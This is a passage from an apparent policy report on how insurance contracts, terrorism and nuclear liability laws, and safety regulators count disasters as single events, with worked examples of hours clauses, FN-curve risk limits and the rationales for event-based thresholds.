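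Without a cap, the clause costs the insurer at least £10 million, because it bears the first £10 million twice. With the cap, dividing the storm evenly gains it £25 million. Insurers look for such opportunities. Artemis' *Hours clause questions raised over California wildfire reinsurance claims* reports that some insurers considered claiming more than once after wildfires in California, and adds that a long clause can also let an insurer combine two storms into one claim. *Modeling Fundamental Accounting for the Hours Clause*, from Verisk, which sells catastrophe models, describes how to find the hours in which a simulated windstorm does the most damage.

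An hours clause can limit what an insurer recovers for a slow loss. A loss of £3 million a day for 30 days totals £90 million, but no 72-hour period contains more than £9 million, which is too little for the insurer to recover anything. If the clause allows 168 hours instead, each full week of the same loss contains £21 million, and the insurer recovers £44 million over four weeks.

#### The pandemic as a catastrophe

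English courts had to apply an hours clause to Covid-19. The insurer Covéa had paid for business interruption after the government closed schools and nurseries on 20 March 2020, and it claimed on its reinsurance. Keoghs' *Covid-19 a catastrophe for reinsurers but just the one catastrophe* explains that Covéa could recover only if it showed more than £10 million of losses from "one catastrophe". Each nursery's loss was small, so the claim depended on counting the losses together.

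The reinsurer, UnipolSai, argued that a gradual build-up of infections was not a catastrophe, but the Court of Appeal accepted that the outbreak just before the closures was one. The exponential rise in cases that March could qualify even if a catastrophe has to be sudden, according to HFW's *Reinsurance, Catastrophes and Hours Clauses*.

UnipolSai also argued that it owed money only for the first 168 hours of closure. Stewarts' *Court of Appeal determines Covid-19 pandemic was a catastrophe under reinsurance contract* reports that the court upheld the award to Covéa. The court reasoned that a nursery suffers its loss when it has to close, so income lost in later weeks is part of a loss that began within the 168 hours. The clause therefore limits when the harm may start, but not how long it may last.

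English lawyers normally test whether losses come from one event by looking at the "unities" of cause, time and place, and at people's intentions if they acted deliberately. The court decided that a "catastrophe" in these contracts did not have to pass that test, partly because the hours clause mentioned occurrences lasting 504 hours (three weeks) over a wide area. BCLP's *The COVID-19 pandemic and catastrophes in reinsurance contracts* stresses that this conclusion depended partly on the contracts' wording, so it may not help an insurer whose contract uses "event" instead of "catastrophe".

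### Joining harms by declaration

A legislature can avoid some of these arguments by letting an official decide. After the attacks of 2001, Congress created a programme under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. An attack counts only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as an act of terrorism after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury.

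The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* sets out two industry-wide thresholds. A single attack must cause more than $5 million in losses before the Secretary can certify it. The government then pays only if losses from terrorism over the year exceed $200 million, the programme trigger, which a 2015 law gradually raised from $100 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Even then, each insurer must bear a deductible.

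The programme therefore applies one test to each event and another to the year's total. Suppose terrorists carry out thirty attacks in one year and each causes $8 million in losses. The Secretary can certify all of them, and their combined losses of $240 million exceed the trigger. FEMA's indicator has no test for the year's total.

The yearly total also has an arbitrary cutoff. Two attacks that each cost $150 million pass the trigger if they happen in March and October of the same year, but not if they happen in December and the following January. Attacks below the $5 million minimum don't count toward the total, however many there are.

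Congress may raise the minimum for certifying an attack. The programme expires at the end of 2027, and on 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to the end of 2034, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) reports. The Senate would also have to approve the extension. The bill would raise the minimum to $10 million in 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), so none of the thirty attacks of $8 million would then count. The Treasury would also have to make its final decision within 90 days of announcing that it was considering an attack for certification, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

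The Treasury has never certified an attack, so nobody knows how a Secretary would treat several bombs that one group set off in different cities over a month. Calling them a single act could help if some of the bombs did little damage, because their losses would then count towards the total.

### Two cases in which the count changed

Officials sometimes revise their first count of events. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's nuclear regulator rated the damage on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7 and helps governments tell the public how serious an event is. In the days after the tsunami, it recorded eight separate incidents at Daiichi and a second plant, Fukushima Daini (World Nuclear News, *Fukushima moved to Level 7*, 2011). It gave Units 1, 2 and 3 at Daiichi a provisional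 level 5 each, and gave Unit 4 and three reactors at Daini level 3 (Dalton, *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, 2011).

On 12 April the regulator replaced the three level 5 ratings with one level 7, the highest on the scale. *Provisional INES Level 7 Rating*, a notice from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, explains that the new rating covers the accidents at Units 1, 2 and 3 as a single event and is based on the estimated total release to the atmosphere.

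Treating the three accidents as one event probably did not raise the rating by itself. Each level on the scale represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity, so three level 5 events of similar size would together still fall short of level 6. The rating probably rose mainly because of the new estimate of the release, since the first ratings were based largely on damage and lost cooling inside the plant.

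The regulator left Unit 4 at its separate level 3, according to NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7*, although it stood on the same site and the same tsunami had struck it. If the regulator had grouped reactors by tsunami, the event would also have included Unit 4 and Daini. For a similar accident in the United States, the Congressional Research Service counted three incidents when it calculated the limit on liability. Both counts are sensible, because a single rating shows the public how much radiation has escaped, while separate incidents make more money available to the victims.

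The other case concerns cyber attacks on two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op, which disclosed in late April 2025 that hackers had broken into their systems. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which the insurance industry set up to measure the effect of such attacks on the UK, treated the two attacks as one event. Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts* reports that the Centre put the event in Category 2 on its "hurricane scale". TechRadar's *M&S and Co-op hacks publicly defined as a single attack* reports that the Centre estimated the cost at £270 million to £440 million.

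Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* lists the Centre's three reasons for treating the attacks as one event: one group was probably responsible, the attacks came close together, and the methods were similar. The Centre needed more than one of these reasons, because a single gang may attack companies for ten years, and unrelated gangs may strike in the same week or copy each other's methods.

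The same group claimed an attack on Harrods, another retailer, at about the same time. The Centre left Harrods out because it had too little information about the cause and impact. M&S bore most of the losses, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*, so adding the Co-op changed the total less than adding a second company of similar size would have. But under the Centre's approach, the size of an event can depend on what victims are willing to disclose.

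### How far an event can stretch

In most of these cases, people agreed on the main facts but counted the events differently. The number of events is therefore partly a legal choice, which usually depends on its consequences. The factory whose routine emissions kill 60 neighbours over ten years is a good test of how far that choice can go.

Under Willis's wording, the emissions would probably be one occurrence with 60 deaths, because each day's smoke is part of a series of similar causes and the length of time is irrelevant. The Paris Convention's formula, if it applied to chemicals, would give a less certain answer, because the smoke has a single origin but a judge might not accept ten years as "a certain period of time". An hours clause of 168 hours would split the ten years into about 520 occurrences. An official with the power to declare an event could declare the factory's emissions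 a single event, but would have to choose when it began and ended, such as the day the factory opened and the day it fitted filters.

The law can count gradual harm as one event if its drafters group harms by cause and set no time limit. But a threshold then no longer separates catastrophes from ordinary risks. A factory that killed one neighbour every two years would reach 60 deaths after 120 years without ever becoming more dangerous.

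Harm spread over many places is easier to count as one event than harm spread over several years. If a drug company contaminates one batch of medicine and it kills 60 people in 40 towns, most people would call this a single event, because one mistake at one factory caused every death. The case for a single event is weaker if the drug was made correctly and has a rare side effect that kills 60 people over several years. The company's decision to sell the drug contributed to every death, but each death also depended on a doctor's decision to prescribe it, and a court could reasonably treat either decision as the event. Anyone interpreting "single incident" in California's AI law will face a similar choice.

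Harms that share only a type of cause are not one event. Suppose 60 factories with different owners each kill one neighbour through their emissions in the same year. No mistake, plan or source links the deaths, and even Willis's definition requires "one series". The government's failure to limit emissions should not make the deaths one event. By that reasoning, every road death in a country would belong to one event, because the same legislature set the speed limits.

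## How safety limits weigh one large accident against many small ones

Most severity thresholds only separate severe events from minor ones. Regulators of hazardous sites sometimes also limit how often accidents of each size may happen. These limits show how many small accidents the regulators regard as equal to one large one.

Regulators distinguish individual risk, the chance that an accident kills a particular person, from societal risk, the chance that one accident kills many people. Suppose each person in a single cottage near a chlorine tank has a one in a million chance per year of dying in a leak. If a developer builds homes for 500 people at the same distance, each new resident faces the same individual risk, but societal risk rises because a burst tank could now kill hundreds of people.

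Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has guidelines for both individual and societal risk. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the upper limit for an individual at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. These limits rarely matter in practice, because most British industries do much better. They are also the same whether a hazard threatens one cottage or a whole housing estate, so HSE needed a separate limit for societal risk.

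### How to read an FN curve

Engineers show societal risk on a graph called an FN curve, where F stands for frequency and N for the number of deaths. To draw one, an analyst lists the accidents that could happen at a site and estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. An invented chemical plant might have three:

| Accident | Deaths | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
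| Pipe leak | 4 | once in 1,000 years |
| Hose failure while unloading a tanker | 30 | once in 20,000 years |
| Burst tank | 200 | once in 1 million years |

For each number N, the analyst then works out how often accidents would kill N or more people. Only the burst tank could kill at least 100, and it happens once in a million years. The hose failure and the burst tank would each kill at least 10, and one or the other happens about once in 19,600 years. All three accidents would kill at least one person, and one of them happens about once in 950 years. The curve can only fall or stay level as N rises, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10.

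A regulator can set a limit by drawing a line on the same graph. A site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point. The TU Delft textbook *Safety Standards* gives the general formula, in which the frequency of accidents with N or more deaths must not exceed C/N^α. The constant C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. If α is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and the textbook calls the limit risk neutral. If α is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, and the limit is risk averse.

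### The British and Dutch limits

HSE proposed that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people should be intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The limit applies to one major industrial activity, such as all the chemical plant a company runs on one site, or a cross-country pipeline.

The limit is based on a judgement about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. The number therefore comes from what politicians accepted in one place, not from a theory of how bad large accidents are. HSE described its criteria as guidelines and warned that they might not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

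California's SB 53 also uses the number 50, defining catastrophic risk to cover deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people from a single incident. No known source links the two figures, and both sets of drafters could easily have chosen a round number independently. HSE's limit also combines the number of deaths with a frequency, which the Californian definition does not.

The Dutch limit is much steeper. The decree *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004) set guide values for the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people near a hazardous site. These values follow 0.001/N², where N is the minimum number of deaths, so the exponent α is 2.

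HSE published only one point, but its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for inspectors of major hazard sites, extended that point into a line covering other numbers of deaths, with an α of 1. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance. The table compares this line with the Dutch guide values and shows each frequency multiplied by the number of deaths.

| Deaths (N) | HSE, extended line | Frequency × deaths | Dutch guide value | Frequency × deaths |
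|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 1,000 years | 0.01 a year | once in 100,000 years | 0.0001 a year |
| 100 | once in 10,000 years | 0.01 a year | once in 10 million years | 0.00001 a year |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | 0.01 a year | once in 1 billion years | 0.000001 a year |

The engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that the product of accident frequency and number of deaths is the same everywhere on a risk-neutral line. On the Dutch line, this product falls tenfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Dutch officials would therefore treat one accident with 100 deaths as equivalent to a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each, which would kill 1,000 people in all.

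Multiplying in this way is a simplification because the frequencies are cumulative, so the Dutch frequency for 10 deaths also includes accidents that kill 50 or 5,000. If a site's curve followed the Dutch line exactly, accidents with 10 to 99 deaths would kill about 0.000175 people a year on average, and accidents with 100 to 999 deaths about 0.000018, which is still almost a tenfold drop.

At 50 deaths, the Dutch formula gives a frequency of once in 2.5 million years, 500 times lower than HSE's limit. The invented chemical plant would easily meet the British limit but exceed the Dutch guide value tenfold at 100 deaths. HSE's limit marks the point beyond which a risk is intolerable, and companies must keep reducing smaller risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Dutch value was a guide, so an authority could approve a site above it, but the authority had to compare the site's risk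 with the value in its published reasons, consider how residents would get to safety, and let the regional fire service advise. The Dutch limit on individual risk, however, was binding, at one in a million a year for ordinary homes.

Neither limit would apply to the factory whose routine emissions kill six neighbours a year, because an FN curve covers accidents and the Dutch decree counts only deaths that result from an "unusual occurrence" at the site. If an analyst treated each death as a separate event and extended HSE's line down to one death, the limit would be one death in 100 years, and the factory would exceed it 600-fold. A risk-neutral line can in principle limit frequent small harms, but only if the analyst counts them as events.

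### Why large accidents might deserve extra weight

People react more strongly to many deaths at once than to the same number in separate accidents. TU Delft explains risk-averse limits by this aversion, contrasting 1,000 deaths in one explosion with 1,000 separate traffic deaths. To study what shapes such reactions, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risk of many activities and technologies. The ratings depended less on how many people each one killed in a year than on qualities such as whether it could kill many at once, and whether those exposed had chosen the risk or could control it.

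A large accident also does harm beyond the deaths. A village that loses 100 of its 300 residents may not survive as a village, whereas 100 deaths spread across a country would not threaten any one community's survival. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), from the Dutch network of safety specialists Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, accordingly describes societal risk as a possible measure of social disruption.

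The remaining argument is that if a regulator loses public trust, it may find it harder to do its job at every other site. HSE's guidance for inspectors distinguished societal risk, which is about frequencies and numbers, from the wider "societal concern", which includes public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator.

HSE's examples suggest that the size of an accident explains only part of this concern. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Officials then proposed licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though few people had died in such activities and licensing was normally for hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations. The public supported the idea, and the rules took effect in 1996. Deaths from domestic gas also continued to cause concern, although the annual risk in the late 1990s was only about 1 in 1.5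 million and the accidents were small and separate. People were angry that some landlords had skipped simple safety checks.

The Dutch scale starts at ten deaths, so four deaths would fall below it. The number of deaths is a poor guide for regulators who want to reflect public concern, because people also care who died and whether somebody was to blame.

The argument from dread also applies to deaths outside large accidents. HSE used cancer as its example of a dreaded cause of death, and noted that nobody had agreed how much extra weight such deaths should get. Cancer from pollution usually kills people one at a time over many years. If dread justifies extra weight, these deaths should get some too, but an FN curve gives it only when people die in the same accident.

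### Whether every death should count equally

The simplest objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that a death is as great a loss to the victim and the family whether or not anyone else died that day. The extra weight can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose an authority can pay for either a stronger tank or a better valve. Each year the tank would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills 100 people, and the valve a 1 in 2,000 chance of one that kills 10. On average the tank would save 0.001 lives a year and the valve 0.005. If the authority squares the number of deaths in each accident, as the Dutch formula implies, the tank scores 0.1 and the valve 0.05. The authority would choose the tank and save a fifth as many lives as it would with the valve.

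Someone who favours the extra weight could accept this result, since its purpose was to avoid the larger disaster. The statistical problem is harder to accept. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that limits of this kind are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. A hypothetical example using HSE's extended line shows how this can happen, even though that line gives no extra weight to larger accidents.

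| | Possible accidents | Average deaths a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern works | 50 deaths once in 4,000 years | 0.0125 | fails |
| Southern works | 10 deaths once in 1,250 years, 100 deaths once in 12,500 years and 1,000 deaths once in 125,000 years | 0.024 | passes |

The southern works kills almost twice as many people on average and could kill 1,000 at once, yet only the northern works fails the test. An inspector using the line compares the frequency with the limit separately at each number of deaths, so a site can come just under the limit every time and nobody adds its risks together. The Seveso notification criteria have a similar gap, since an accident can narrowly miss several of them and still need no report.

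Evans and Verlander propose that regulators instead minimise "expected disutility", the average harm from accidents. This method would rank the southern works as worse. A regulator using this method could still count each death in a large accident as more harmful than a death that occurs alone, so it doesn't settle the ethical question.

HSE moved some way towards this view. In guidance, it told its inspectors that research had questioned giving explicit mathematical weight to an accident's size, and that they should rely on the average number of deaths instead. It set the upper boundary at 75,000, apparently in deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year. The extended line gives the same value if the worst possible accident kills 1,000 people. Both works in the example are well below this boundary, including the one that fails the test at 50 deaths.

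Giving each death equal weight seems the better starting point for choosing between ways to save lives. Disruption and loss of trust are real harms, but squaring the number of deaths is a crude way to measure them. Under the Dutch formula, an accident with 1,000 deaths is 10,000 times as bad as one with 10, whether it happens in a large city or empties a small town. Estimating the disruption separately and adding it to the deaths would make more sense, although nobody has a reliable way to do so.

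### What regulators do with these limits now

Britain's limit has been weak in practice. HSE once estimated that about 50 of roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. According to the inspectors' guidance, the policy was not to force companies to reduce purely societal risks. Companies were expected to take cheap measures voluntarily, and perhaps to make larger changes when old equipment needed replacing. HSE consulted on a fuller policy, but *Societal Risk*, its briefing for expert advisers, shows that technical questions remained open.

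Societal risk can still affect how much a company has to spend. British companies must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that this judgement should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Suppose a measure costs £500,000 and would prevent 0.05 deaths over its lifetime. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million for each death avoided, the benefit is £82,500, so the cost is about six times the benefit. The company could refuse if inspectors require spending of up to three times the benefit, but not if they require up to ten times. HSE's guidance mentions ten as a suggested maximum but doesn't make clear how the multiple should rise with the risk.

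The Dutch government went further and dropped the compulsory curve when a new planning law took effect on 1 January 2024. An evaluation had found that the curve meant little to local politicians and residents, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. Authorities now mark the areas around a hazardous activity where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors, and consider societal risk when they allow buildings there. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, a draft decree with an explanatory note, describes a practical advantage of this approach: planners can now consider useful measures that never changed the calculated result, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the danger.

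The reform kept a minimum accident size. Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, as NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet for the Dutch fire service, explains. They may still ask for a calculation of the societal risk. The province of Zuid-Holland chose to write the old guide value into its own policy for the new system, according to its *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*. Elsewhere, the extra weight given to a large accident depends mostly on local officials' judgement.

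## Why these laws measure catastrophe event by event

A regulator who counts every death equally may still have practical reasons to treat one large accident differently from many small ones. Six reasons recur in the history of these laws: a sudden accident can overwhelm hospitals and budgets, insurers fear many claims at once, a single event is easier to prove, officials can judge it quickly, exceptional help has to be limited, and legislators tend to write laws with a particular accident in mind.

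A reason can explain why legislators built a law around events without showing that they had to. One way to test a reason is to imagine the same total harm split among several unrelated causes. If the problem the reason is based on would remain, the reason may support some threshold, but not one that measures the harm from each event separately.

### Overload

Suppose a region has 20 hospital beds for serious burns, and each patient needs one for 20 days. Sixty patients spread evenly over a year would occupy between three and four beds on average. If one explosion burned all 60 on the same day, 40 would have no bed.

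Congress wrote this concern into the Stafford Act, under which the President must find that a disaster is more than the state and local governments can handle. The European Union expressed a similar concern in the recitals that set out the Seveso Directive's purposes, noting that the costs of a major accident fall on the country concerned as well as on the company. The directive therefore requires sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to have emergency plans, which operators and authorities must test and revise.

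But overload depends on how concentrated the harm is in time and place, not on how many events caused it. Three unrelated fires that each burned 20 people on the same afternoon would leave hospitals as short of beds as one fire that burned 60, although any one of the three would only have filled the beds. A contaminated medicine that injures 60 people across 40 towns is a single event, but it overloads no hospital. The overload argument therefore supports a limit on the harm within a given time and area, whatever caused it.

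How long that time should be depends on the resource. A burns ward can recover in weeks, while a state budget may need a year or more. Three storms between March and August leave hospitals time to recover, but the repairs all come out of much the same budget. Slow harm can exhaust a budget too. A state that can spare $15 million a year for repairs and loses $20 million a year to subsiding roads falls $5 million further behind every year, even without any sudden event.

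Sudden harm can overwhelm the capacity to respond, which is still a good reason to treat it differently. Earthquakes and explosions concentrate their damage, so counting by event is a reasonable shortcut for them. It works badly when several modest events happen together, or when slow damage grows faster than the money available to repair it.

### Insurance

In the mid-1950s, American companies that wanted to enter the nuclear industry began asking insurers for $50 million to $100 million of liability cover. A $5 million policy was large at the time, and insurers in the United States and abroad could probably offer $20 million or less for any one risk, according to Butler's 1959 actuarial paper, *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*. In 1956 the insurers formed two pools, which had 141 and 105 members by 1959 and could together offer $60 million per risk.

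These laws measure catastrophe by event because their drafters were worried about claims that arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 factories, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will rarely see more than 130. If a single cause would hit either every factory or none, the insurer still averages 100 claims a year, but all 10,000 arrive together in about one year out of 100. It would need far more money in reserve.

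A reactor accident could produce losses of the second kind. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, estimated that a complete meltdown of a large reactor could cause anywhere from no casualties to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, and from about $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage. Insurers could also face claims from the same accident under the ordinary policies of the reactor's suppliers and neighbours. From 1958 they excluded the more severe nuclear risks from those policies so that members of the pools would not pay twice.

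The Price-Anderson Act provided up to $500 million of government cover on top of the insurance pools' policies. Without such an arrangement, a very large accident would probably have bankrupted the company responsible and left the injured with nothing, according to Brown's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a study for a group of energy contractors.

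Claims can also be linked without any accident. If thousands of workers breathe the same dust for 20 years and fall ill in the same decade, an insurer that covered their employers would face all the claims together. Butler listed the slow emergence of claims among the special difficulties of nuclear insurance, and compared it with insurers' experience of dust diseases and hearing loss.

The government promised its $500 million for "each nuclear incident", but the insurers' pools set one total limit for each policy, however many accidents it had to cover. They thought "accident" and "incident" were too vague. Butler wrote that if the limit depended on either word, nobody would be very sure where the insurance started or stopped.

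The two kinds of cover could leave a gap between them. Suppose a reactor had two accidents that each did $50 million of damage. A $60 million policy would pay in full for the first and have $10 million left for the second. If the government's cover for the second accident began only above $60 million, nobody would pay the remaining $40 million. The pools believed that officials could write the government's agreements to close this gap, though Butler would have liked the statute to be more specific.

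A nuclear industry can also exist without a cap on liability for each accident. Brown lists Finland, Germany, Japan and Switzerland among the countries with unlimited nuclear liability. In the United States, insurance pools paid out about $522 million between 1957 and 2018, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, which argues for keeping the Price-Anderson Act. Three Mile Island accounts for a little over $70 million, or about 13 percent, of that. No accident has cost enough to draw on the second layer of money, which reactor owners would provide jointly.

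The financial argument justifies limiting what insurers can lose from linked claims. A limit per event is one way to do this, but the insurers, who had the most to lose, preferred a limit on total losses.

### Proof

A single event gives victims a date, a place, a likely defendant and a rough idea of who else was affected. After Three Mile Island, residents and businesses filed many lawsuits in state and federal courts, which became one case in Harrisburg. In September 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic harm to people and businesses within 25 miles of the plant, and $5 million for a public health fund. Because the accident had a known location, the lawyers could define the group of victims by distance from the plant.

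The circle was much more useful for lost income than for illness, because a resident with leukaemia would still have had to prove that the accident caused it. Butler had foreseen this problem twenty years earlier and added that some genetic injuries might appear only in a later generation.

For victims, an identifiable source can matter more than an identifiable event. Brown counts only two substantial settlements under the part of the Price-Anderson Act that covers government contractors. Neighbours of the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio received about $78 million, and neighbours of the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado received more than $300 million. Both groups complained mainly about contamination over years of operation, so they could not rely on a single date. But each group lived near one obvious source, and few other businesses handle the radioactive materials involved.

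In the Rocky Flats case, a federal appeals court also allowed neighbours to claim for nuisance under state law although they had not proved that a "nuclear incident" had occurred. In 2021 another appeals court called that case unique and ruled that the act displaces state-law claims arising from a nuclear incident, so victims elsewhere may not be able to rely on the Rocky Flats ruling.

A definite event also helps investigators, because they can ask who was on duty and which safeguard failed. This is a good reason to collect reports event by event, but it isn't a reason to collect them only for severe events, since a near miss can be just as instructive.

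### Speed and certainty

Officials can often apply a measured threshold soon after an accident. If a chlorine tank held 8 tonnes in the morning and 6 tonnes after a leak, the government knows almost immediately that the release exceeds 1.25 tonnes, the amount at which it must notify the Commission.

The nuclear test was much slower at Three Mile Island, where the NRC took almost thirteen months to decide. The insurers acted far sooner. According to the American Nuclear Society, their representatives reached Harrisburg the day after the accident and opened an office on 31 March. By 2 April they had advanced money to 2,400 people, and payments peaked at $167,286 on 9 April. In all, they paid about $1.2 million in evacuation costs to 3,170 people and over $92,000 in lost wages to 636 people.

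The insurers could pay these families quickly because they had money ready and the expenses were easy to check. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-645* (1966), which amended the act, also made emergency payments easier to offer, because such a payment does not count as an admission of liability and is deducted from any later settlement. Early payment therefore does not depend on officials deciding how severe the event was.

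The severity test may even have made the process slower. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation in Congress, had expected it to be complicated. In 2000 the NRC argued that experts could now estimate financial damage in time, and its staff cited several studies, according to the paper by Travers. One was a telephone survey of people near Three Mile Island, published in October 1979, about seven months after the accident. Another, on house prices, came out in April 1981, two years after the accident. Experts could reuse such methods and might work faster next time, but the NRC normally has to decide within 90 days of publishing its request for evidence.

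To decide quickly and with certainty, officials need a quantity they can measure and a date on which to stop counting. An event with a clear end provides that date, but so does a fixed period. The US Treasury adds up insured losses from terrorism over a calendar year, so the end date is set in advance. The panel at Three Mile Island had to choose an end date itself, and the residents' lawyers disputed it. The need for speed and certainty is therefore a reason to use measured quantities and fixed periods, but it is a reason to count by event only when the event has a clear end.

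### Rationing

A threshold reserves special help for exceptional cases. In its 1966 report, the Joint Committee saw "no pressing need" to use the special nuclear procedures in situations that "can well be taken care of by the traditional system of tort law". KMC, a company that opposed changing the criteria, quoted this passage to the NRC in 1985. A nuclear utility official had earlier warned the NRC that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and might eventually make cover hard to obtain. The effect on premiums would probably have been small, because doses at Three Mile Island, the most serious accident at a US commercial plant, were below even the lowest threshold that the NRC proposed.

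The Joint Committee's argument depends on ordinary law working well enough for everyone below the threshold. Two people might each receive 30 rem and later develop cancer. One lives in a town where a large release exposed thousands of people and contaminated their homes. The other was cycling alone past a plant when a small amount of gas escaped. The cyclist's dose exceeds the 20 rem criterion, but one cancer years later does not meet the damage criterion, so the waivers would not apply.

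The cyclist has to prove negligence and sue in time, which are the problems the waivers were meant to solve. She may be worse off than the people in the town, because she was the only person exposed and has no other victims to share the cost of experts.

A minimum dose for each claimant would have kept out the nuisance suits that insurers feared without excluding the cyclist. Congress could have allowed the waivers for anyone who received more than 20 rem, however many people the accident harmed. So the need for rationing justifies a threshold, but not one that depends on how many others were hurt.

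The case for a minimum size per event is stronger where each event has a fixed cost. Every disaster declaration ties up some of FEMA's staff, however small the disaster. If running one costs $2 million in staff time, it makes little sense to open a declaration to deliver $1 million of aid. Even here, officials could put three small storms under one declaration and pay the fixed cost once.

### The accidents legislators had in mind

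The second recital of the current Seveso Directive names six accidents: Seveso, Bhopal, Schweizerhalle, Enschede, Toulouse and Buncefield. All six were sudden. For example, a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, a warehouse caught fire at Schweizerhalle, near Basel, and a fireworks depot exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede. The European Commission wrote in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) that "political awareness has sharpened" in the wake of these accidents.

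In the same proposal, the Commission also responded to the disastrous 2010 oil rig accident in the Gulf of Mexico. The directive does not cover offshore drilling, but the Commission cited the accident when it promised to look at stronger environmental rules for offshore rigs and to consider extending existing legislation to them.

The main changes of 2012 followed a change in the EU's system for classifying chemicals, not an accident. The directive's list of substances no longer matched the new system. The Commission's wider review found that the directive's basic structure, which had hardly changed since 1996, was sound. The companies, governments and campaign groups it consulted generally agreed that no major changes were necessary. The event-based approach dated from the 1982 directive, and the review gave little reason to reconsider it.

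Congress had no reactor disaster to draw on when it wrote the Price-Anderson Act, so it relied on an imagined accident. By 1959 the nuclear insurance pools had received reports of two minor incidents and no claims. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of nuclear regulation, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission updated its estimate of such an accident in 1964 and 1965, when the act was due for renewal. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that the core of a large reactor melted, every safety system failed, and the containment building had a large hole in it.

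They calculated that such an accident could contaminate between 10,000 and 100,000 square kilometres and cause $17 billion of damage. Estimates of its likelihood were far less precise. A contractor could conclude from the operating record, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year, while some experts thought it might be as low as one in a billion. The AEC feared that the damage figures would alarm the public and did not publish them. In June 1965 it told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident had become less likely but could do more damage than the AEC had thought, and that this made renewing the act more important.

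A year later Congress created the ENO test for a similar kind of accident, a large and rapid release, but the 1979 accident was slow and released little. Legislators can fit a law too closely to an imagined accident as well as to a remembered one. In both cases, the accident they had in mind explains why they wrote the law around events, but it doesn't justify leaving out other kinds of harm.

### Which reasons matter most in each regime

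The reasons carry different weight because meeting each threshold has different consequences. Even within nuclear law, the financial argument better supports the cap on liability, while rationing better supports the ENO test. For chemical accidents, the main influence is the directive's history, although overload better justifies the directive's emergency plans. The ratings below are judgements based on the legal texts and the records of how officials applied them.

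| Reason | What it requires | Nuclear accidents | Chemical accidents | US disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Harm close together in time and place | Little weight | Some, for emergency plans | **Most weight** |
| Insurance | A limit on linked claims | **Most weight** for the liability cap | Little, since the directive does not require insurance | Little |
| Proof | An identifiable source | Some, mainly for economic losses | Some, for learning from accidents | Little |
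| Speed and certainty | A measurable quantity and a date to stop counting | Intended, but weak in practice | Some, for notification | Some, for early damage estimates |
| Rationing | A cut-off of any kind | **Most weight** for the ENO test | Some, for the stricter duties | Strong |
| History | Nothing, as it explains the form without justifying it | Strong, from an imagined accident | **Most weight** | Some |

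## How the law handles harm that builds up without an accident

A factory whose routine emissions kill 60 neighbours over ten years would meet none of the event-based thresholds, but there are other legal responses that don't require anyone to identify an accident. Regulators limit what the factory may emit, and its neighbours can sue. If enough people fall ill, legislators may set up a fund to pay them.

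### Limits on routine releases

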